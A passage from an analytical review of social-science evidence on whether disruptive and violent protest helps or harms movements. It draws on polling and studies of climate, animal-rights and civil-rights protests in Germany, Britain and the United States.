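Young Germans also became more critical of climate activists. In a study of young people's environmental attitudes, the share who agreed that climate activists mainly spread exaggerated panic and agitation rose from 34% to 64% in two years, according to *Kurzfassung zentrale Ergebnisse Zukunft Jugend fragen 2023* (2024). The study also found that 70% felt climate campaigners wanted to dictate how they should live. Fewer respondents than before took part in demonstrations or online campaigns for the climate, whereas most backlash data cover only opinions.

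These numbers are the strongest evidence that a radical flank can hurt its whole movement, because they concern climate activists in general. The blockades are an obvious possible cause, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also pushed up energy prices, and by the spring of 2023 Germans were arguing bitterly over a law to phase out oil and gas boilers. Either could have turned people against climate campaigners even without the blockades. The 86% figure doesn't help separate these causes, because respondents were guessing at other people's opinions.

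YouGov asked British adults whether they had a favourable or unfavourable opinion of the campaign group Just Stop Oil. It surveyed 4,246 adults on 18 April 2023, just after the group had disrupted the World Snooker Championship, and 3,700 on 6 July.

| Date | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2023 | 16% | 51% | 34% |
| 6 July 2023 | 17% | 64% | 19% |

The April totals come from YouGov's *Do you have a favourable or unfavourable opinion of the campaign group* (2023) and match the summary in DJS Research's *51% of Brits have an unfavourable opinion of the Just Stop Oil* (2023). The July row assumes that YouGov listed its answers in the same order. If so, the group's small share of favourable answers did not fall in those eleven weeks, and almost everyone who formed an opinion had an unfavourable one. Part of the change may be an artefact, because YouGov recorded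 six possible answers in April and five in July, and people who lose a way of declining to answer have to choose something else.

In a separate YouGov poll of 2,069 adults for the University of Bristol, also in July 2023, 68% disapproved of Just Stop Oil, in line with the later figure, and 44% had a very unfavourable opinion of it. Yet 82% of respondents thought climate change was very or fairly important. University of Bristol's *New survey reveals British public generally think disruptive, non-violent protesters* also reports that respondents generally preferred a fine or something milder to prison for nonviolent disruptive protesters. Most people who disliked Just Stop Oil evidently still cared about the climate, and many did not want its members jailed.

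### The Grand National

The animal rights group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, on 15 April 2023. Social Change Lab had arranged nationally representative polling around the event, and Animal Rising gave it internal figures on recruits and donations. The group also told the researchers which attitudes it hoped to change, so these were outcomes the activists themselves wanted to be judged on.

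In a study for Social Change Lab, Rogers, Özden and colleagues found that Animal Rising's protest had worsened attitudes on several measures. The more people had heard about the protest or the group, the less they agreed that society has a broken relationship with animals, and the less they wanted to change how it treats animals used for entertainment. People who knew more about the protest also became more inclined to find this use morally acceptable, and more negative about vegans. Social Change Lab is broadly sympathetic to protest, so a result that an activist group would not have wanted is easier to trust.

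The harm was concentrated among people who already had unfavourable views on animals' interests. The protest had a positive effect on people with very favourable views, but there were far fewer of them. This split resembles the weak polarising trend in the M25 study, and it makes the average effect less useful to campaigners. The result should worry a group that wants to win over the indifferent majority, but it may matter less to one that is short of volunteers, since Animal Rising's sign-ups and donations rose sharply around the race.

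Animal Rising did receive plenty of attention. Its name appeared in more than 400 articles in a single day, and its spokespeople were invited to more than 60 interviews. People who had heard more about the protest also said they had thought more about animal welfare in the past week. Both halves of the activist's dilemma thus appeared together outside a laboratory. As in the M25 study, however, awareness of the protest was not randomly assigned, so its link with worse attitudes may not be causal.

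### From dislike of protesters to loss of the cause

On its own, the Bristol poll cannot show that the public's dislike is limited to the protesters, because concern about the climate might have been even higher if Just Stop Oil had never existed.

Surveys that ask people directly how protests affect their support are not much better evidence. The University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests* found that 46% of respondents said disruptive but nonviolent actions lowered their support for efforts to address climate change, 40% said they made no difference and 13% said they raised it. Among Republicans, 69% said their support fell, but many had little support to withdraw, and some may have given that answer to express irritation. Among Democrats, 27% said their support fell and 21% said it rose, which suggests a small net loss at most.

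Comparisons over time or between randomly assigned groups have produced mixed results. Social Change Lab found no loss of support for climate policies across three surveys during the British protests of April 2022 (*Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss*). Joly and colleagues found no significant change in support for the protesters' demands. In the British experiment by Nylund and colleagues, people who read about a blockade and spray paint were more concerned about climate change, and more willing to act on it, than people who read about a peaceful rally. Nylund suggested to Anthropocene Magazine that climate change may now be so widely recognised that support for action persists despite annoyance with activists. The French experiment and five of the six American ones had contrary results.

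Nylund's explanation is plausible for the difference between climate change and less familiar causes, but it cannot account for the French result, which also concerned the climate. Sample size may explain more. If the French team divided its participants evenly, it had a good chance of detecting a 0.1 standard deviation loss of support for the cause. To have the same chance, Joly and colleagues would have needed a loss of about 0.17, and Nylund and colleagues one of about 0.25, so these smaller studies would probably have missed a small loss. The comparisons also differed. The French team compared extreme protest with a control condition, whereas the German and British teams compared it with a peaceful protest.

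So the most defensible estimate is that a group that blocks a road loses a lot of support and its cause loses much less. The rise in concern that Nylund found does not fit this well, and neither do the preliminary results in Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. The project collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years, randomly selected 100, favouring those with more readers, and showed them to a fairly representative sample of adults. The effects on environmental attitudes were mostly positive. Real articles are a fairer test than invented ones because journalists often explain what a protest is about.

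James Ozden, who also worked on the Grand National study, has a different objection to the American experiments. In his critique of *Feinberg et al., 2020*, he points out that every participant read about a protest, whether it was moderate or extreme, while in real life many more people hear about the extreme one. A blockade could therefore raise support less per viewer but more overall. In an invented example, a march that reaches a million people and raises support among them by two points wins 20,000 supporters, while a blockade that reaches ten million and raises support by one point wins 100,000.

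The objection succeeds only if a blockade does some good per viewer compared with hearing nothing. If it instead lowers support by one percentage point, reaching ten million people loses the movement 100,000 supporters, and more publicity makes the loss larger. Ozden is right that experiments comparing extreme tactics only with moderate ones cannot show whether disruption is worse than silence. The French experiment did have a control condition, and support for the cause fell below it. However, its participants answered straight after reading, and a test of this kind captures little of whatever the cause might gain from staying in the news.

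### How long backlash lasts

Social Change Lab's *Short and long-term effects of disruptive animal rights protest* reports that six months later, the link between awareness of the Grand National protest and worse attitudes to animals had disappeared. A new national sample also held more favourable attitudes than the sample interviewed before the race. The researchers think the protest probably contributed to this improvement, but they concede that unrelated events could explain it, and the study's design cannot show which explanation is right.

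The disappearance of the harm is more informative. Anger at a spoiled sporting event probably fades. But the analysis depended on people remembering how much they had heard about the April protest, and by October many would have forgotten. It would miss anyone whose opinion of animal activists had dropped for good but who no longer remembered why. Some of the protest's benefits may also have faded, since people who have forgotten it are unlikely to think about animal welfare because of it.

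The Grand National protest was also a single event, whereas Last Generation blocked roads for months. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reported an experiment with 4,757 people who cared about animals more than average. It found that disruptive protest could worsen even their attitudes in the short term, and named blockades of KFC drive-throughs among the less effective tactics. Social Change Lab thought that such losses could compound during periods of frequent protest. The two-year decline in German support for the climate movement is consistent with this, but two years of expensive energy might also explain it. No study has followed randomly assigned people through repeated exposure to real protests, so six months of recovery after one horse race is weak evidence that a long campaign does no lasting damage.

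Even a temporary backlash can matter if it coincides with a decision. A parliament that votes on a bill in the fortnight after a blockade does so when the public is angriest. A year later, that anger has probably faded. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* notes that the organisers of the Grand National changed several rules to protect horses the year after the protest. By then the backlash that Social Change Lab had measured was gone. Nobody has shown that the protest caused the changes.

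## The case that disruption wins attention but changes few minds

Some researchers doubt that disruption changes people's opinions much in either direction, though both its defenders and its critics expect it to. They think a blockade draws attention to an issue for a while, but that most people keep the same opinions once news coverage fades. In *The Power of Protest, Part I*, Ratner describes the political scientist Omar Wasow's work on how civil rights protests in the 1960s set the news agenda, and concludes that protest has great power to set agendas but that "its power to persuade is limited".

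If this is right, an issue's salience should jump after a protest while opinion on it hardly moves. The prediction about opinion is harder to test, because a small survey usually cannot distinguish a small change from no change.

### Fourteen waves of American protest

The economists Gethin and Pons (2024) had enough data in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* to look for small changes in opinion. They sorted most of about 110,000 recorded American protests between January 2017 and May 2022 by topic, then looked for sudden surges. They found 14 waves, all with broadly liberal aims. These included the Women's Marches, the March for Our Lives for gun control, the 2019 Climate Strike and the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020.

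Gethin and Pons measured attention and opinion separately. For attention, they counted tweets and Google searches about each protest wave's issue, and used a monthly Gallup poll that asks roughly 1,000 Americans to name the country's most important problems. For opinion, they relied mainly on a survey of nearly 500,000 people conducted between July 2019 and January 2021, and on an annual election study with at least 20,000 respondents a year.

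Their first method was an event study, which lines up the waves by starting date and follows the average answer before and after. If support for a carbon cap had been flat for two months and jumped in the week of the Climate Strike, the graph would show a break. But whatever triggered the protest may also have caused the break. Seeing how Floyd died, for example, might have changed people's attitudes to race in June 2020 even if nobody had marched. Gethin and Pons therefore repeated the analysis for six waves that organisers had planned months ahead and that no single event had triggered: the March for Science, the Climate Strike and four Women's Marches.

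Their second method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in places that had protests with the change in places that did not. In an invented example, support for stricter gun laws rises from 50% to 54% in counties with a march and from 46% to 49% in counties without one. The estimated effect is 4 points minus 3, or 1 point. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that moved the whole country at once, such as a school shooting, but it also removes any effect the protests had through national television, which reached every county. The two methods have opposite weaknesses, so a result that appears in both is more credible than one from either alone.

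| Outcome | Whole country, before and after | Six planned waves only | Places with more protest against places with less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about the issue | +0.9 standard deviations | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Google searches about the issue | +1.7 standard deviations | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Naming the issue as a top national problem | +0.15 standard deviations in the first month | +0.05 in the first month | No significant effect |
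| Liberal answers on policy questions | +0.8 percentage points | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Would consider voting for Donald Trump | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Online attention rose sharply and returned to normal within about ten days. After Gethin and Pons accounted for differences between counties in politics, race and education, the local figures for tweets and searches shrank to about a fifth of their original size but remained statistically significant. The share of people naming the issue as a top problem gradually returned to its old level after three or four months.

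The null results on opinion are precise enough to leave room only for small effects. Comparing counties with and without protests, Gethin and Pons could rule out a change of more than 1 percentage point in policy views. For four of the protest waves, they could still rule out a change that large three years later, so those protests do not seem to have persuaded people slowly either.

The Floyd protests were the exception. Nationally, the share of people giving liberal answers on racial issues rose by 4 points, and the share who would consider voting for Trump fell by 2 to 3 points. In the local comparison, racial attitudes moved by only 1 to 2 points more in counties with protests, and this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other county characteristics. Gethin and Pons accept that Floyd's death and its coverage, rather than the marches, may have changed minds.

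Size does not explain why this wave stood out. The first Women's March drew more than 4 million people, and the March for Our Lives involved almost 5,500 protests, more than any other wave, but neither consistently changed political attitudes. Gethin and Pons suggest that exceptional media coverage made the difference. *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), a retitled version of their paper, adds election results and politicians' behaviour, and argues that rule-breaking protest has more impact than orderly demonstrations. This inference depends on one wave that differed from the others in many ways. Most of the other waves consisted of conventional marches, so their null results are also weak evidence that road blockades fail to change minds.

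Other reviewers have reached more hopeful conclusions. Social Change Lab collected natural experiments on four movements and reported that protest shifted voting by roughly 1 to 6 percentage points. *Do protests work*, a review limited to the highest-quality research, puts the probability that protests work in certain contexts at 90%, but calls it unclear how well the results generalise. These findings conflict less with Gethin and Pons than they seem to, because Social Change Lab chose unusually influential movements to learn what protest can achieve at its best. Gethin and Pons included every surge that they could match with survey data, so their average contains many protests that achieved little. Their figures are a better guide for campaigners who expect to run an ordinary campaign.

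### Climate protest and public concern

In April 2019, supporters of Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group, blocked five central London road junctions for ten days, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024) combined a panel survey with an experiment to study how the protest affected opinion.

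In the panel, a polling company questioned 832 people before the protest, 540 of them during it and 442 some weeks afterwards. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9% to 48%, and then to 50%. Environmental concern was 0.06 standard deviations above its starting level during the protest and 0.16 above it in the final survey. Support for disruptive protest, willingness to take part in activism and dissatisfaction with the government's climate policy did not change significantly on average.

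The rise in concern is weak evidence of persuasion. Kenward and Brick tested five attitudes across three pairs of surveys, and neither increase would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests. People who learned of Extinction Rebellion between the surveys did not become more concerned than people who had still not heard of it. School strikes and a David Attenborough documentary about climate change also drew attention that spring.

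For the experiment, Kenward and Brick recruited 1,441 other people in the first 31 hours of the protest, before most had seen much coverage. Some watched a BBC report on the blockade, some read a Daily Mail article about it, and some watched a video in which an activist explained why they had joined. A control group watched a news item about Shakespeare's house. None of the reports significantly changed concern about the environment. The activist video raised support for the disruption by 0.6 standard deviations, a large effect for this literature, but raised willingness to join in by only 0.1. The BBC report slightly raised support for the disruption, but the Daily Mail article did not.

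These differences between sources may explain why the panel's views on disruption spread further apart even though the average did not change. Views on the environment did not polarise. Extinction Rebellion paid for the study, and Kenward took part in the protests, but the researchers published their data and fixed their main hypotheses before analysing it, which limits how far their sympathies could have shaped the results.

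Concern barely moved, but salience rose by at least 10 points, as the attention view predicts. According to Kenward and Brick, the share of people in YouGov polls who chose the environment as one of the country's three most important issues rose from about 17% just before the protest to about 27% afterwards. Climate Emergency Fund (2026), which has an interest in showing that climate activism works, gives the later figure as 29%. Judging by the timing, Kenward and Brick think Extinction Rebellion was the main cause.

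Kountouris and Williams (2022), in *Do protests influence environmental attitudes*, used a household survey that happened to be running at the time to compare people interviewed before the protest with people interviewed after it. Kenward and Brick report that this comparison showed a fall in opposition to national measures against climate change. That would be a change in opinion as well as attention, though the method cannot separate the effect of the blockade from that of other climate news in those weeks.

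One way round this problem is to study many protests, since other news is unlikely to raise concern about the climate every time. In *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, Brehm and Gruhl (2024) studied 17 protest dates in Germany between 2016 and 2020, which they identified from the evening news of the two main public broadcasters. They took 24,535 answers from a long-running national survey that interviews people throughout the year, and compared those given in the fortnight before each protest with those given in the fortnight after.

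The share of people concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after a protest. The result held when Brehm and Gruhl left out any one protest, and widening the window to 90 days gave almost the same figure, so the rise outlasted the news coverage. About 81% of Germans were already concerned in 2015. If the remaining 19% are the people a protest can win over, the 1.2-point gain means roughly one in sixteen of them changed their answer. No group, including people on the political right, became significantly less concerned.

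Brehm and Gruhl also compared school-strike demonstrations with protests by two groups that practise civil disobedience, Extinction Rebellion and the anti-coal movement Ende Gelände. Concern rose by 1.0 point after the school strikes and by 1.6 points after the other protests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is limited evidence about the effect of blockades because the researchers sorted protests by organiser. Of the 13 events they classed as confrontational, four were demonstrations or a climate camp, most of the rest took place at coal mines, power plants or forests, and only one blocked roads in a city. The data also end before Last Generation's road blockades, so they cannot show whether these caused the later fall in German support for the climate movement.

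A 1.2-point rise in concern is compatible with the American null results on policy. Worrying about climate change is closer to thinking about it than to supporting a particular law, and people can start to worry without wanting to pay a carbon tax. American opinion on climate is also more divided by party, which leaves fewer people open to changing their minds.

Social Change Lab measured views on specific policies when Just Stop Oil blockaded British oil depots in April 2022. YouGov surveyed about 2,000 adults each time before the main protests (29 March), during them (9 April) and after most of them (19 April). Average support for Just Stop Oil's goals, measured by questions that did not name the group, was 4.61 on a seven-point scale in the first survey and 4.67 in the last. The confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.03 standard deviations to a gain of 0.10, which excludes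 even the modest loss of support for the cause that several survey experiments found, at least over three weeks. Concern about climate change and agreement that fossil fuels damage the environment also stayed level. In the last survey, 18% of respondents supported the protests and 56% opposed them.

The share of the public willing to act rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, an increase that Social Change Lab equates to about 1.7 million people. The increase is uncertain because it was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.02) but not after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested (p = 0.09). People were no more willing to volunteer, donate or join civil disobedience, so the increase must have come from less demanding actions such as talking to friends, writing to a member of parliament or going on a lawful march. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the lab published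 its work, argued that respondents may give the answer they think a researcher wants, and that heavy coverage of a protest could strengthen that tendency.

The blockades also won much less attention than Extinction Rebellion had in 2019. Google searches for Just Stop Oil peaked at only 3% of Extinction Rebellion's peak. Social Change Lab attributes the gap to the invasion of Ukraine, which had filled the news since February. Disruption can therefore annoy people without winning much attention.

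### What a hundred news stories did to their readers

Vandeweerdt's trial avoids the main weakness of before-and-after polling by randomly assigning people to read one of 100 real news articles or nothing. The researchers compared 2,573 readers, about 26 per article, with 649 people who read nothing. Just Stop Oil dominated the coverage, and much of it concerned harsh legal penalties for protesters.

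Reading one article raised salience and support for environmental policies, but made people less likely to call themselves environmentalists. Vandeweerdt gives the changes as 13%, 3% and 5%, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points. The baseline for salience was 13%, so a rise of "13%" could be to 26% or to only 14.7%.

Given the sample size, the reported changes make sense only as percentage points. With these numbers of readers and non-readers, chance alone could produce a gap of about 3 points in the salience measure and about 4 points in the other two. If the changes were relative, salience would have risen only to 14.7%, and the share who called themselves environmentalists would have fallen by 2.7 points (5% of 54%). Both changes would be well inside the margin of error, but Vandeweerdt says that both results are outside it.

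| Outcome | People who read no article | People who read one article |
|---|---|---|
| Name the environment as a top national problem | 13% | 26% |
| Support the environmental policies, on average | 47% | 50% |
| Agree "I see myself as an environmentalist" | 54% | 49% |

Even on this reading, the 3-point rise in policy support is smaller than the 4-point margin for a simple comparison. A more sensitive analysis, such as one that adjusts for people's age and politics, might still find the rise significant. But this is the least secure of the three results, and the case that these protests helped depends heavily on it. Concern about climate change and willingness to act did not measurably change.

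The articles raised policy support by 3 points and lowered environmentalist identity by 5, so they did more good than harm only for a campaigner who values a point of identity at less than 0.6 points of policy support. A campaigner who values the two equally should see a net loss equivalent to 2 points of policy support.

The threshold of 0.6 is uncertain because, given the sample, the true fall in identity could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9 points. If it was 1 point, identity would have to matter three times as much as policy support for the protests to have done net harm. If it was 9, a third as much would be enough.

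Vandeweerdt's team is inclined to think that policy support matters more. Support for a policy makes it harder for a party to drop, as the Conservatives did with the 2035 date for ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars. The team also suspects that some people who had just read about activists rejected the word "environmentalist" to avoid resembling the people in the article, not because they cared less about nature. The study measured no fall in willingness to act, which supports this explanation, because a real loss of commitment should have reduced that willingness.

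Other evidence supports a higher value of *w*. Earlier research links environmentalist identity to behaviour, and in the trial, the readers whose environmentalist identity fell most gained least in policy support. A group that depends on volunteers might reasonably value identity more than a group that lobbies ministers. When Vandeweerdt's team informally polled 12 colleagues in the field, six thought the gain in policy support mattered more, one thought the loss of identity did, and five thought it was too uncertain to say.

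The trial measured the effect of one article immediately after participants read it, so it cannot show what repeated coverage does. British environmental attitudes weakened over the same two years, according to Vandeweerdt, so any gain from the coverage was too small to reverse the trend.

### When attention is worth having

The assessment above leaves out the 13-point rise in salience, by far the largest effect. Vandeweerdt gives it less weight because salience fluctuates more than other attitudes. Part of the rise must also come from reminding people of the issue, since those who have just read about an environmental protest are likely to mention the environment when a researcher asks about national problems.

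A lasting rise in salience could still matter if most people already agree with the protesters. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of voters favour an end to new oil licences and 40% oppose it, and that 5% of each side would change their vote over the issue. A government would lose 3% of the electorate by refusing to act and 2% by acting, a difference of 1 point that is easy to ignore. If protests raise the share who would change their vote to 15% on each side, the government would lose 9% by refusing and 6% by acting, a difference of 3 points. The incentive to act has tripled although nobody has changed their mind about oil, but a government might still not respond to it.

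The same arithmetic can hurt even a movement with majority support, if its opponents care more. Suppose that 5% of the 60% in favour would vote on the issue, but 10% of the 40% against. The government would already lose 4% of voters by acting and 3% by refusing. If the protests double both shares, it would lose 8% by acting and 6% by refusing, which gives it a stronger reason to refuse. A blockade could easily have this effect if the drivers stuck behind it remember it longer than the sympathisers who read about it. In Kenward and Brick's data, though, views on disruption seem to have diverged mainly because people who were already sympathetic became more so.

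Attention is also of limited value because it fades. Gethin and Pons found that the public treats an issue as more important for three or four months after a protest, but for only about a month if organisers planned the protest in advance. A campaign that makes an issue more important to the public in March gains little from this if parliament votes in November, unless the protests continue.

Protests also raise concern less when it is already high. Brehm and Gruhl estimated that a protest added 1.4 points less for every 10 points higher that concern already was. Social Change Lab concluded from its own polling that raising general concern about the climate may no longer be the best use of protest in Britain, and that campaigners might do better with issues that get less public attention. But this limit applies more to concern than to salience. In the University of Bristol's 2023 poll, 82%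 of respondents thought climate change important, while 13% of the people in Vandeweerdt's trial who read no article named the environment as a top problem.

Most of this evidence concerns issues such as climate change, race and gun control, on which people had held views for years before the protests began. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar issues, because someone who first hears of a cause through a report of a blockade has no settled opinion on it and may form one based on the blockade.

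## How violence, press coverage and the choice of target change the effect

The studies behind these three positions cover very different acts, from school strikes to throwing stones at employees' cars. Some of the disagreement might disappear if researchers compared similar acts. The most obvious difference is whether the acts were violent, and the best-known evidence on violence comes from the American civil rights era.

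### Protest and the white vote

Between 1960 and 1972, Black Americans organised many nonviolent protests, and more than 750 other Black-led protests escalated to violence. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow examined whether white voters reacted differently to the two kinds of protest. He used the Democratic share of each county's vote in the 1964, 1968 and 1972 presidential elections as a rough measure of attitudes to Black interests, because by then the Democrats had become the party of civil rights law and of most Black voters. A county's total doesn't show how its white residents voted, so he concentrated on counties that were at least 90% white.

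Wasow counted a county as exposed if a protest of some size took place within 100 miles in the two years before an election. That distance roughly matches the reach of local news. He compared each county with itself over time, which removes the influence of permanent local traits, such as a long Republican tradition. He repeated the analysis on pairs of counties similar in population, race, immigration and urbanisation.

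Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 points, while counties near violent protests moved away from them by 2.2 to 5.4 points, depending on the model.

If riots broke out mainly in regions where white voters were already turning against the Democrats for other reasons, this method would wrongly attribute the shift to the riots. So Wasow also used rainfall in a natural experiment on the weeks after the murder of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968. Violent protests broke out in 137 places that month, about 95% of them within a week.

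He used rainfall near each county to predict whether there would be a violent protest nearby, then compared this predicted exposure with the county's vote in November, allowing for its vote in 1964. By this estimate, violent protest lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 points in nearly all-white counties. As a check, he repeated the calculation with rain from April before the murder and from after 10 April, when there were few protests. Neither predicted the vote, as expected if rain affected it only by stopping riots.

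The rainfall check is a good one, but its estimate is suspiciously large. Ordinary comparisons of counties near and far from the same protests put the loss at only 1.6 to 1.8 points. The rainfall estimate may be larger because it removes a bias that hid part of the loss. It may also be too large, because weather systems cover whole regions, so one week of rain provides far fewer independent comparisons than the number of counties suggests. If that week happened to be dry over states that were leaving the Democrats anyway, the method would exaggerate the loss. Both methods show a negative effect, which is a safer conclusion than any particular figure.

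### What the newspapers printed

Few white voters in these counties saw a protest in person. Wasow argues that activists "seed" the news agenda by staging events that journalists want to cover, and that the activists' tactics influence how journalists describe the issue. He tested this with 274,950 front-page headlines from seven newspapers. Nonviolent protest helped predict the next day's headlines about civil rights, and also what members of Congress talked about. Violent protest helped predict headlines about riots. Of the 18 mismatched pairs he tested, such as nonviolent protest and headlines about riots, only one showed a significant link.

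Public concern changed just as sharply. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. Concern about crime and disorder was in single digits until the mid-1960s and reached 41% in August 1967. This later rise is harder to attribute to violent protest, which did not significantly predict opinion in Wasow's month-by-month test. However, the polls were irregular, and he had to estimate the missing values.

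He also examined the wording of 3,213 articles about 500 randomly chosen protests. "March" was about two and a half times as common in coverage of nonviolent events as in coverage of violent ones, while "shot" was about three times as common in coverage of violent events. Among articles that mentioned a store, 46% of those about nonviolent protests described it as the object of a boycott or sit-in, while 77% of those about violent protests also mentioned a riot. These differences do not show that newspapers slanted the story, because part of the contrast is accurate reporting of events such as shootings. A movement can hardly expect newspapers to leave out the violence.

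When police attacked peaceful protesters, by contrast, coverage increased but still used the language of rights and demonstrations. Civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma in Alabama partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers in front of cameras, and they often scheduled Southern protests for the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. In Albany, Georgia, the police chief Laurie Pritchett deliberately restrained his officers. After some people in a crowd threw bricks and bottles at police there in July 1962, the *New York Times* put the story on its front page, and King called off further protests for a "day of penance".

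The civil rights movement's gains from nonviolence therefore depended partly on how its opponents responded. One reporter thought an unprecedented picket line in Hattiesburg, Mississippi, made a dull story because nobody had attacked it. But a hostile response does not always help protesters. The driver's attack in Joly and colleagues' experiment did not increase sympathy for the activists, perhaps because an angry commuter seems less clearly in the wrong than a policeman with a club.

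Wasow had no county-level data on news coverage, so he could not trace a protest's effect through a particular newspaper to its readers' votes. Coverage remains the most plausible link, but he has shown only that protest tactics predicted both headlines and votes.

### The 1968 election

Wasow argues that violent protest probably made Richard Nixon president. He recalculated the 1968 election as if the 137 violent protests had not happened, moving about 2 percentage points of the vote from Nixon to the Democratic candidate, Hubert Humphrey, in every county near one of them. He ran the calculation 10,000 times with small random variations, and Humphrey won about 75% of the time. In the most common outcome, Humphrey gained Delaware, Illinois, Missouri, New Jersey and Ohio and finished with 275 electoral votes, five more than he needed.

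Every run takes the 2-point loss as given and varies it only slightly from county to county, so the 75% is not the probability that the riots decided the election. Wasow chose 2 points as a cautious figure, but he derived it from places that were nearly all white and applied it to every exposed county, including cities with many Black residents. He also assumed that each recovered vote came from Nixon. Some could have come from the segregationist candidate George Wallace, and each of those would have narrowed Nixon's lead by half as much. Humphrey had almost no margin for such errors, since losing any of the four larger states would have left him without a majority.

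Lessons from the 1968 riots may not apply to later protests. In an article by Blei for Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Ryan Enos warned that the riots took place near the peak of racial tension in twentieth-century America, when where people lived was changing rapidly. He added that they caused far more destruction than recent riots. Wasow accepts that a small number of violent protests might have had a different effect, or none.

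### Disliked protests that preceded major laws

Wasow's results for nonviolent protest seem at odds with polls from the time. In a 1961 Gallup poll, 61% of Americans disapproved of the Freedom Riders, who rode buses in mixed-race groups through the South to challenge segregation, and 57% thought sit-ins and similar demonstrations would hurt Black Southerners' chances of integration. Two years later, 60% had an unfavourable view of the planned March on Washington. In 1964, 74% thought mass demonstrations were more likely to hurt racial equality than to help it. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act that summer and the Voting Rights Act a year later.

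These polls disprove a simple version of the backlash argument, that a movement cannot win while most people dislike its methods. They also show that people's guesses about how a protest will affect others deserve little weight. Most Americans (74%) expected demonstrations to hurt a cause that was about to win its most important law, so the 86% of Germans who thought Last Generation was damaging the climate movement's reputation could also have been wrong.

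But the polls cannot show that the disliked protests caused the laws, because we cannot observe what would have happened without the sit-ins. A president with a large majority in Congress, the murder of his predecessor and years of lawsuits also mattered. Defenders of unpopular protest also tend to choose this example because the movement won. Many equally unpopular movements achieved nothing, and their poll numbers are seldom cited. The 1961 polls may encourage a group that 64% of the public opposes, but they don't show that it will succeed.

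### Los Angeles in 1992

Evidence from one city, Los Angeles, seriously challenges Wasow's finding that riots lose votes for their cause. As Wasow acknowledges, Enos, Kaufman and Sands found that violence there produced a liberal shift on some education measures. The riot began on 29 April 1992, after a jury acquitted four white police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black man. Fifty-four people died, and the damage exceeded $1 billion. A primary election took place less than a month after the violence ended.

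The ballot included separate proposals to borrow money for public schools and for universities. Californians had voted on a similar pair in June 1990. The researchers reasoned that voters connected public schools, but not universities, with the rioters' grievances, because most pupils near the riot were Black or Hispanic. They therefore used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in support for universities between the two elections from the change in support for schools.

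The estimated gain in the area around the riot was 4.9 points overall, 7.3 among Black voters and 2.8 among white voters. Gains were larger closer to the intersection where the violence started. The same calculation gave a result close to zero in San Diego, San Francisco and the state as a whole.

New voters seem to explain much of the change. Almost 25,000 people registered in the area in the week after the riot, up from about 5,600 the week before. Some would have registered anyway, because the riot had interrupted registration and officials extended the deadline. But the newcomers were more likely to be Black and to live near the violence. Those the researchers could trace were still voting as regularly as other registrants in 2004. A survey of 426 Black residents found no change in their views on education spending, so the riot apparently brought supporters to the polls without changing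 their opinions.

In Los Angeles County as a whole, including the suburbs beyond the mountains, the gain was only 0.3 points, compared with 4.9 points in the area around the riot. If the two figures are comparable, voters in the rest of the county must have moved against the schools. The researchers do not draw this conclusion, but it fits their suggestion that people near a riot may sympathise with it while people further away react against it.

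This would also explain why the findings from Los Angeles and 1968 differ. Wasow studied white voters choosing a president, often dozens of miles from any violence, while Enos and his colleagues studied a racially mixed city voting on its own schools. Enos's team also suggests that one riot may win sympathy and a series of riots may exhaust it. A movement could benefit from the local reaction if many of its potential supporters live near the protest and don't yet vote. A campaign that depends on national opinion is closer to Wasow's case.

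The researchers in the Los Angeles study had only two elections to compare, so they could not check whether support for schools and universities had been moving in parallel before 1992. Something other than the riot could have increased city voters' support for schools, but its effect would have had to be strongest near the riot's centre.

### Violence against a group that most people despise

An experiment can separate the effect of violence from everything else that happens during a riot. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran one in *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), before their experiments on contrast. They gave 800 people of varied political views an account based on recent clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters. They theorised that violence makes a group look unreasonable, so onlookers identify with it less and then support it less. Onlookers may also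 view the group's opponents more favourably.

Anti-racists lost support when they used violence, although they had started with considerable public sympathy and the white nationalists they opposed were deeply unpopular. Robb Willer told Stanford News (2018) that in some cases the violence increased support for the white nationalists. Violence by the white nationalists did not change opinions of them, because people already considered them extremely unreasonable.

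That last result does not mean that a hated group can be violent without consequence, because people who already give it the lowest possible rating cannot express a worse opinion. The result does suggest that a respected movement has more reputation to lose. The Barcelona riot is consistent with this, since the anti-austerity movement lost the most support in the parts of the population where it had the best chance of growing.

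The experiment is also the clearest evidence that an assault counts against the attackers even when most people dislike the victim. It is more relevant to an act such as the 2026 attack on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, than studies of road blockades are.

### Armed groups beside peaceful campaigns

Violence might lose public sympathy but still frighten a government into making concessions. Haines's donation records cannot show whether this happens, because funding is only a means to a political end. Datasets of whole campaigns allow a more direct test.

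Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, counted how often mainly nonviolent campaigns reached their goal of removing a government or winning independence. They distinguished armed groups that grew out of the campaign from others fighting in the same country.

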